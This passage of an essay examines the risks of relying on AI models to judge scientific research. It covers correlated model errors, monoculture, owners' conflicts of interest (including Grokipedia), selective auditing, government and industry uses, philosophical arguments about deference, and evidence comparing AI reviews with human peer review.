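Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such failure. When the nine were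 unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. The majority verdict was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

People make correlated mistakes too. On the same kind of task, Kohli estimated the effective number of independent judges at 4.0 to 5.8 for people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, since their own majority defined the right answer. Still, it suggests that an editor with several AI verdicts would learn more by asking a person than another model.

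Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and instructions as judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and at 0.34 across families, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and, as Kohli reports, found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

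*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the baseline for independence and on the models and questions chosen. For example, models tend to fail together on hard questions. Kohli accounted for question difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the gap in the main test and at most about a third in the others.

The objection is stronger against *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Part of that correlation is therefore shared bad luck, which using more diverse models would not remove.

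None of these tests used research papers. The closest evidence is Thelwall's test of retractions, where the models' misses overlapped more than independent errors would, but by less than one might expect from the other figures.

### When every institution makes the same sensible choice

One model could end up judging most of science without anyone planning a monopoly. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described the mechanism in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

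In an invented example, three funders each employ reviewers who judge a finding correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A reader who follows the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. Then all three funders buy the same model, which is right 85% of the time. Each funder becomes more accurate, but the three now always agree, so the reader is right only 85% of the time. The reader will probably also trust the verdicts more than before because they are unanimous.

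Monoculture also changes how mistakes are spread across journals. Suppose ten indexes each wrongly reject 5% of sound journals. If they err independently, about 40% of sound journals lose at least one listing, but practically none lose all ten. If all ten use one model, 5% of sound journals lose every listing and the rest lose none. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same. *Monoculture Robust Learning* credits Rishi Bommasani and colleagues with a measure of this pattern, in which separate systems built on shared components keep excluding the same people. It also cites work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg on matching markets, such as job markets, where monoculture can help applicants see which matches are realistic but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk. A journal editor might well prefer one predictable standard to ten inconsistent ones, as long as the journal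 meets it.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extended the worry from verdicts to the questions researchers ask. They warned of "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. They also warned that people may mistake the AI's standpoint for objectivity and stop seeking out other standpoints. They argued that this could happen but did not measure it. The tests on rhetoric make it somewhat plausible, because the AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers that stated their limits carefully. If one journal used such a judge, it would frustrate its authors, but if every journal used the same one, researchers across a whole field would learn to leave out their caveats.

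### Checking research about one's own products

A company that owns an AI judge can have a stake in its verdicts. Google's tool has reviewed thousands of computer science manuscripts before two conferences, and an OpenAI model has audited 2,500 AI papers. Such papers often compare the companies' products or report their failures. If a company's tool checked papers critical of the company more thoroughly than others, each flag might still be correct, and readers could not detect the pattern.

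This is a reason for caution, not evidence that any company has biased its checker. The bias could also be unintentional. A developer that tests its checker mainly on its own researchers' papers will find and fix false flags on those papers first.

AI companies already do much of the judging of their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, so that companies would no longer choose who evaluates them. A journal could easily apply the same principle by never using a company's model to check papers about that company. Using a rival's model would avoid the company's conflict of interest, though it would probably make many of the same unintended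 errors.

Outsiders can also test for this kind of bias directly. A tester could take 200 papers that compare AI models, swap the product names throughout, and run the checker on both versions. If the flags change with the names, something other than the research is affecting the verdict. But testers have to repeat the test each time the company releases a new version of the checker.

Replacing a model also casts doubt on its earlier verdicts. Suppose an index uses a model to grade 10,000 papers and a newer version disagrees about 800 of them. If the index keeps the old grades, it relies on a model it has replaced, but if it adopts the new ones, authors whose papers had passed may suddenly come under suspicion. Once the company withdraws the old model, nobody can run it to find out why the two versions disagree. Statcheck avoided this problem because its rules were public.

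### Grok and the rewriting of the record

Elon Musk proposed the most ambitious plan to let one owner's AI decide what counts as known. In June 2025 he announced on X that xAI would use its chatbot, Grok, to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result. That September, according to Fortune (2025), Musk said Grok would read a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly.

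The encyclopedia Grokipedia followed on 27 October 2025, with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles did. In a random sample, the rewriting was concentrated in Wikipedia's best articles, especially those on biography, politics, society and history. It also found dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Infowars, which is known for conspiracy theories. PolitiFact noted that articles often carried the words "Fact-checked by Grok". Where articles departed from Wikipedia, PolitiFact found new text that was unreferenced, unsupported by its citations, misleading or opinionated.

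Grokipedia's owner had a clear conflict of interest because the encyclopedia has entries on Musk and on OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, as The New York Times' *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* reported. Readers could suggest changes, but Grok decided which to accept. By early 2026, Grok was also submitting most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

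Grokipedia later stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 pages. They found that none had been decided in the three months before they published in August, and that 13,002 were still waiting. Before the stop, the system had accepted about three-quarters of factual corrections, and a typical decision had taken about three minutes. Users had noticed the stop, but xAI had not explained it.

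The log of past verdicts had also changed. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, many edits once listed as accepted appeared as rejected, with a message that the highlighted section could not be located. One actress's page had ten approved edits from the launch week, and nine of them were now marked "rejected" although their content seemed to be in the article. This looks much more like a software fault than a decision to punish contributors, but anyone who relied on the log to study how Grok judges claims would still have reached false conclusions.

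So far, Grokipedia is a long way from rewriting human knowledge. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate that AI systems' answers have cited it 356,000 times, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia. Some fear that such a reference work will displace others, but the figures do not yet support this. It is documented, however, that a single owner altered the record of past decisions and stopped hearing objections without notice. An index of AI verdicts on scientific papers would be a smaller project, but the same fault there would change the labels on researchers' work, and a university might act on a new label before anyone discovered the mistake.

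### An accurate tool aimed at one side

The third route is possible even with an unbiased model and a careful owner. Suppose 20 equally precise trials test a chemical's effect on health. Ten show an effect of 0.30 and ten show none. Half the trials in each group contain a disqualifying error, and a tool detects every such error without raising any false flags.

| Trials audited | Trials left (effect / no effect) | Average effect |
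|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 10 | 0.15 |
| Only those that found an effect | 5 / 10 | 0.10 |
| Only those that found none | 10 / 5 | 0.20 |
| All | 5 / 5 | 0.15 |

Whoever chooses which papers the tool reads can move the average result of the trials by a third in either direction, even though every removal is justified. Appeals against the removals would rightly fail. Precision and recall can't reveal the problem either, because both are 100% on the papers the tool reads.

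To detect selective auditing, readers need to know which papers the auditor checked and how it chose them. "We found serious errors in five studies linking this chemical to disease" means little without the number of studies checked and the error rate among studies that found no link. An auditor could avoid suspicion by checking every paper on a question or a random sample of them.

### The "Gold Standard Science" order

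The political setting for such choices changed in the United States on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal agencies to use science that meets nine principles, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. Agencies must also weigh studies by quality and relevance and, where they can, publish the data and models behind influential conclusions. Few scientists would object to these aims. The order doesn't mention AI, and it governs how agencies use science, so it gives them no power to retract journal articles.

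One provision requires agencies to review their actions, including scientific evaluations, from the previous president Joe Biden's term (20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025) and revise them to comply. Another puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of the process for handling alleged violations and correcting scientific information. The appointee may consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up that process but does not have to.

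Critics focused on the appointee. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objects that the order lets a political appointee decide when findings need "correcting" and discipline those responsible, but does nothing to prevent political interference before findings come out. The order's text is slightly narrower on discipline, since the appointee can only refer cases to personnel officials. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) adds that the order revokes Biden-era integrity policies meant to reduce such interference.

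Defenders of the "Gold Standard Science" executive order point to its principles. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) called the order a "sea-change in national policy". CEI also stresses that agencies must allow for dissenting views and protect employees who hold them.

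Both sides can find support in the text, but the critics have the better case on selection. Besides the choice of dates, the order's main scientific examples (school closures during Covid-19, a forecast for right whales and a climate scenario) are all cases in which, according to the order, an agency exaggerated a danger. It gives no example of an agency playing one down. An incoming administration naturally examines its predecessor's work, and some of the criticisms may be right. But a review confined to those years can't show that agency science was worse then than before or after. An accurate AI judge would let an agency carry out the same one-sided review faster.

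### Official uses of AI since the order

The clearest documented case of officials delegating judgment to AI concerns grants, and it began a month before the order. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that they asked it: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They targeted grants from the Biden years.

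In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional (Collins 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She also found no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense" (quoted by the SDNY Blog). The case concerned funding, not the truth of any research finding, but its reasoning would seem to apply equally to an agency that blamed an AI judge for discarding studies the agency disliked.

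A second case involves evidence that may never have existed. In September 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked new Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Of seven articles the department cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). The judge called such citations a "hallmark" of AI. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that officials used AI.

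HHS is also building a generative AI tool to search reports of health problems after vaccination and propose hypotheses about harms. Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026) reports that development began in late 2023, before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, took over the department, and that HHS had not yet deployed the tool. Experts fear that Kennedy will present its hypotheses as findings. Anyone can file a report, and the database of reports has no comparison group, so the tool can suggest harms but can't establish them. Searching only for harms is proper in a safety system, and earlier searches uncovered a rare clotting disorder and cases of heart inflammation, but treating the output as a balanced verdict on vaccines is misleading.

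Governments have also wanted AI to score published findings. Adam Russell, who conceived the SCORE programme at DARPA, imagined a kind of credit score for science that would show officials which findings could support a policy, according to The New York Times (2026). The systems were too inaccurate for that. In Britain, the government-backed metascience unit plans a "basket" of AI-driven indicators of research quality, covering aspects such as rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). The unit wants each indicator validated before use. If funders later tied money to one national basket, every university would have a reason to produce whatever research scored well on it.

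A government can influence even an AI judge that it doesn't control. The Trump administration has been removing datasets and studies from national libraries, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. An AI system that searches what remains may weigh it fairly and still give a distorted answer.

### Industry's choice of target

Companies can also influence which research AI tools scrutinise. Tony Cox, a risk analyst and former Trump adviser, is developing an AI tool to review epidemiological studies of pollution, with funding from the American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby. EHN's *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* summarises the Guardian's investigation of the project. The tool looks for studies that mistake correlation for causation. Cox described the aim as "critical thinking at scale" in emails quoted in SEJ's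 *Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts About The Dangers*. Critics fear the tool will automate an old industry tactic of casting doubt on evidence of harm until regulators give up or run out of time.

The funding and purpose are documented, but the delay to regulation is still a prediction. Cox's question is legitimate, because people in polluted areas may differ from others in income, smoking and many other respects. But it is relevant to nearly every observational study, so a tool that applies it only to pollution research will make that research look unusually weak.

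Critics can test the system themselves. *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* describes an experimental version that is free to use online, so anyone can run it on studies that the chemical industry likes to cite and publish both sets of results.

### Outsiders with cheap tools

The best argument against this worry is that power over the scientific record was concentrated long before AI. Vincent Larivière, Stefanie Haustein and Philippe Mongeon calculated in *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (2015) that five publishers accounted for more than half of all papers published in 2013. One company's decision to delist a journal drove away most of the journal's authors. Outsiders used to have few ways to check such institutions at scale. Now a first AI check of a paper costs less than 50 cents, so $10,000 would cover 20,000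 papers.

Some outsiders already use this. Two people founded Audit Clinical Evidence with simpler tools. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes InfluenceMapper, which searches studies for ties to companies. Researchers tried it on the evidence about whether benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame cause cancer, where industry funding could have affected the results. When Kennedy claimed that science did not support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, the New Republic's writer asked the AI research tool Elicit, which reported that studies consistently found no association and gave the same answer when the question was reworded.

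Days later the government narrowed its recommendations for several childhood vaccines. Elicit's answer gave a journalist a quick way to check a powerful official, but no say in the decision. Cheap tools let more people flag papers, but editors, index owners and agencies keep the power to correct, retract, delist and regulate.

Automated judging is also less cheap than it looks, because people have to check the results. At the rate of the GPT-5 audit, 20,000 papers would produce about 93,000 flags. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, that is about 15,500 hours, or a year's work for about nine people. A trade association can pay for that more easily than a doctoral student can, and a group that skips the checking will publish thousands of false accusations.

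In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli argue for large-scale machine auditing, with visible results across all scientific fields. Checking every paper would remove the main danger of selective audits, which is that someone chooses the targets. It would also make whoever runs the engine extremely powerful, and the engine's blind spots would affect every field. Funders could limit these dangers by publishing one random list of papers and paying several independent groups, with different tools and human checkers, to audit the whole list.

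## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI judge, and what should people still decide?

People can reasonably defer to an AI judge when it has a better record than specialists on the kind of case in dispute and a wrong verdict would be easy to undo. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that record, because an AI judge can be more accurate than a specialist overall and still be wrong in most cases where it rejects a study that the specialist accepts.

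### A disputed trial

Suppose an AI judge rejects a trial of a knee operation because the patients in its two groups are suspiciously alike in age. A surgeon who has run similar trials thinks the trial is sound. Of 1,000 such trials, 100 are unsound. The AI judge correctly classifies 90% of the sound trials and 90% of the unsound ones, the surgeon correctly classifies 80% of each, and their errors are independent.

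| AI judge | Surgeon | Unsound trials | Sound trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | 72 | 18 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 18 | 72 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 8 | 162 |
| Accepts | Accepts | 2 | 648 |

The knee trial belongs in the second row, where 72 of the 90 trials are sound. The surgeon is therefore right in four out of five disputes of this kind, despite having a worse overall record than the AI judge. Most trials are sound, so the AI judge's 10% error rate produces 90 false rejections, and the surgeon recognises most of them. If half of all the trials were unsound, the AI judge would be right in 69% of these disputes.

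### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014) defends an unusually strong form of deference in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. She argues that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons on the question, not just add to them. This is the preemption thesis, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Someone counts as an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working out the answer myself. Zagzebski had people and institutions in mind, including the Catholic Church, but other philosophers have since applied the idea to machines.

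The main argument for preemption is the authority's track record. If the surgeon adopted all the AI judge's verdicts, the surgeon would be right about 900 trials instead of 800. Giving some weight to the surgeon's own opinion seems only to bring back some of the mistakes.

In the knee trial, however, this policy would probably lead the surgeon to the wrong answer. Zagzebski could fairly reply that the AI judge is not an authority on disputed rejections, since the surgeon judges those better. But the surgeon can identify a disputed rejection only by forming an opinion of the trial, and under preemption they must set that opinion aside.

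Other objections don't depend on base rates. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption is especially odd when the person and the authority already agree. A surgeon who found a real flaw in a trial, then heard that the AI judge had also rejected it, would have to replace a good explanation with "the machine rejected it". Jennifer Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that we should not always add an authority's reasons to our own, or always replace ours with them.

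An authority can also go badly wrong. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, discusses Zagzebski's example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills daily. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, allows laypeople to reject such advice if other authorities disagree with it, if it contains a logical mistake, or if it implies something false in another field. These grounds need no medical training, so an editor with no knowledge of surgery could use them against an AI judge, for example if its report gave two different sample sizes for one group.

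### One reason among several

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI makes the problems with preemption worse. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. AI systems can also shape what people read, which makes it harder to notice when a trusted source has gone wrong. And if a system gives a verdict without reasons, people who discard their own reasons are left with none.

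The last point applies better to a classifier's score than to a language model's written critique, although the written reasons may not have produced the model's verdict. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. Language models often give different answers on repeated runs, which is similar to hesitation, but a user who runs the judge only once will not see this.

Lange's alternative treats an AI verdict as one reason among others. The user normally defers to a system with an established advantage, but holds back in any of four situations:

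- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The right response then depends on why the surgeon thinks the trial is sound. They may know that the hospital paired patients by age before randomly assigning one of each pair to the operation. That would innocently explain why the groups are unusually alike, and if the paper doesn't mention it, the AI judge could not have taken it into account. In that case, the surgeon should hold back under the fourth condition. If the paper merely looks careful to them, only the third condition could justify holding back, and it is unclear whether a person who is right 80% of the time is "comparably reliable" to a machine that is right 90% of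 the time.

The editor has a harder problem because, to someone who knows nothing about knee surgery, the surgeon and the AI judge are both authorities. Under Lange's third condition, the editor shouldn't defer to the AI judge, but the condition doesn't establish what to believe instead. The editor could decide that using counts like those in the table, but no one has collected them.

Lange sensibly suggests giving the AI system the missing information and asking for a new assessment. The surgeon should also try a confident but irrelevant objection, because if that changes the verdict too, the first change is weak evidence that the missing information mattered.

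Lange accepts that few current systems meet the requirements for this kind of deference, which include sustained accuracy in their field and continuing checks on reliability. Sustained accuracy is a particular problem for AI judges because developers replace the underlying models so often. When an index switches to a new model, the old model's record doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

### Does authority require understanding?

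Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise involves. According to a summary in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, AI can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. But Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who uses an AI system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority.

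On this view, the surgeon need not believe anything just because the knee trial was rejected. The surgeon might ask the hospital how it assigned patients, and the resulting judgment would deserve more trust than either of the first two. This is good advice when there is time to investigate, but it is less useful to an editor who must decide today whether to warn readers.

A system's lack of understanding is also not enough reason to disbelieve its verdict. People reasonably believe a pregnancy test over their own impressions, even though the test understands nothing. Understanding matters more in unusual cases. The surgeon can see that pairing patients by age explains the similarity in this trial and would do so in others, while a system that has only learned which tables look suspicious may keep rejecting such trials.

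Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, separate authority from expertise. Boisseau rejects the analogy between AI systems and human experts. They reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

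In the case of the knee trial, their position gives the surgeon two sensible ways to respond. The surgeon can treat the verdict as an instrument reading and ask how often the judge wrongly rejects knee trials. They can also treat it as a colleague's opinion and ask for the reasons behind it. The two positions differ on what to call the machine, but either would let the surgeon reject this verdict after learning about the pairing.

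In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) considers whether someone who rejects preemption still owes something to a better-informed source. A modest duty seems right. The surgeon need not adopt the verdict but should look at the ages and explain why they are no cause for concern.

### AI reviews against well-paid experts

The philosophical case for deference assumes that the AI judge is reliable. The most striking recent evidence that AI reviewers can outdo good human ones comes from King and Worthington. They used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on social scientists' drafts before journal submission. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

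King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review every manuscript. In one version it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and in another it had special instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews overall and on up to seven topics, such as methods, framing and sources. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model chose it both times.

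The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which reviews came from AI, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was right.

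A separate audit compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts and found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). This is better evidence than the preferences, because a polished style doesn't change whether a claim matches the manuscript. But the audit counted a claim as wrong only when the manuscript contained evidence against it. It would have missed an AI reviewer's misunderstanding of how surgeons usually assign patients, for example, if the paper didn't discuss it.

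Erz (2026) lists other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Almost all the papers were quantitative, an AI model had generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still believes language models are excellent at reviewing and uses them on drafts.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or better editorial decisions. They warn that research perspectives could narrow and that influence could become concentrated in a few AI providers, but they did not measure either effect. They disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, which sells human reviews, though the result does not favor such a service.

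This study's largest limitation as evidence about judging published research is that nobody in it had to separate sound papers from unsound ones. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, and a review can be very helpful for that without being a good basis for a retraction.

### Why other comparisons disagree

King and Worthington cite two journal studies from 2026 with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were which. They rated the reviews from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria.

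The studies measured different things, so both results may be right. A review can raise fewer kinds of points and still be clearer and more useful to an editor. Length also matters. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that an AI review covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than another human review did, but that this advantage largely disappeared after allowing for length. Turner notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that King and Worthington's AI reviews kept their lead over human reviews of similar length, but that comparison measured preference, not coverage.

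Subject specialists give a more mixed verdict. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any that a human reviewer had raised. This favours using both AI and human reviewers, provided that someone can pick out the mistakes.

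### An extra review for 22,977 papers

In 2025, the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. All the reviews were written in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

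The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. It found 64% of 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of them, so some correct criticisms were lost when the system combined its findings into a final review.

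Authors, reviewers and senior committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, most of which covered human reviews. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and made more technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

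Among the reviewers and committee members, 47% said the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

The last figure could mean that people used the AI review critically, or that they largely ignored it. People may also not notice when something has influenced them. Because every paper received an AI review, the organisers had no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions. Respondents also chose to take part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

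### Is human approval a real check?

Many policies on AI judging require a person to approve the result. This works only if people notice when the machine is wrong, and medical research gives reason to doubt that they do. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misjudged more than half of the cases with incorrect suggestions.

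People who rely on a machine may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into colonoscopy (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, the share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the study covered only a few months on either side of the change.

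Neither study involved people who judge research. Some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey feared that reviewing skills would decline, but the pilot did not test this. Reading a trial report takes longer than reading a scan, which may give people more time to notice a mistake, but it also makes it more tempting to approve without reading.

A human reviewer may not provide an independent check on an AI judge. The newsletter Scalene reports an analysis in which an AI detector flagged some text as AI-generated in nearly 40% of reviews at the journal Organization Science. If a reviewer's opinion comes partly from a similar model, its agreement with the AI judge is weak evidence that the judge is right.

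### When adding a person lowers accuracy

A person who overrules the AI can make the results worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

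Working alone, the AI judge reaches the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000 trials. A surgeon's effect on accuracy depends on which verdicts the surgeon can change.

| What the surgeon does | Correct verdicts | Unsound trials rejected | Sound trials rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Overrules every verdict they disagree with | 800 | 80 | 180 |
| Overturns only rejections | 954 | 72 | 18 |
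| Overturns only acceptances | 746 | 98 | 252 |

A person improves on the AI judge's accuracy if they are right more often than wrong when they overrule it. The surgeon is right 72 times and wrong 18 times when overruling rejections, but right 8 times and wrong 162 times when overruling acceptances. Letting the surgeon overrule only rejections raises accuracy to 95.4%, but it also lets 18 more unsound trials through. If those trials concern a dangerous drug, the higher accuracy may not justify the risk.

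The improvement also depends on the surgeon and the AI judge making different mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, found that access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a person alone than to a person assisted by AI.

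The simplest safeguard for human review is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's. Institutions can also test whether their human checks work by having an editor slip known false rejections into the queue. If a reviewer upholds 40 out of 50, the check catches only 20% of such mistakes. Lange expects partial reliance on AI to preserve people's skills, but offers this as an argument rather than a finding. Having reviewers judge a regular share of papers without AI would give them practice and show whether their accuracy was falling.

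### Setting the threshold for action

The philosophers mostly ask what a person should believe. An editor also has to decide what to do, and the same belief can justify a private question but not a retraction. Let *p* be the probability that a paper is unsound, *C* the harm done by acting against a sound paper, and *B* the harm prevented by acting against an unsound one. Acting prevents harm of *pB* on average and causes harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when:

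p > C / (C + B)

Suppose a private question to the authors does them a little harm if the paper is sound and prevents nine times as much harm if it is not. Asking is then justified when the probability that the paper is unsound is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a wrongful retraction does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the threshold for retraction is 90%.

In the example, a trial that the AI judge rejects and the surgeon accepts has a 20% chance of being unsound. That is high enough to justify asking the authors how they assigned patients, but far too low to justify retracting the paper. Even when both reject a trial, the chance is only 80%, so the editor would still need a specific, confirmed fault before retracting, such as a patient list that contradicts the published table.

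Weighing the harms is partly a value judgment. If a trial guides treatment today, even a low probability that it is unsound may justify a warning, because the damage could be so great. An AI judge can estimate how many patients receive the treatment, but people have to decide how to weigh the risk to those patients against the damage a mistaken warning would do to an honest author.

The following division of labour takes account of both the harm and how easily someone can undo it.

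| Use of the verdict | If the verdict is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback to authors | The author wastes some time and ignores it | The author |
| Choosing papers to investigate | Honest authors answer unnecessary questions | The AI judge, with a random sample of other papers as a check |
| Rating a trial for an evidence synthesis | Doctors may rely on a distorted result until the next update | A reviewer who rates the trial before seeing the AI rating |
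| Public warning | The journal can withdraw it, but not everyone will notice | An editor who has confirmed a specific fault |
| Retraction or delisting | The damage to authors and later research may be permanent | An editor or index owner, after notice, reasons and a chance to reply |

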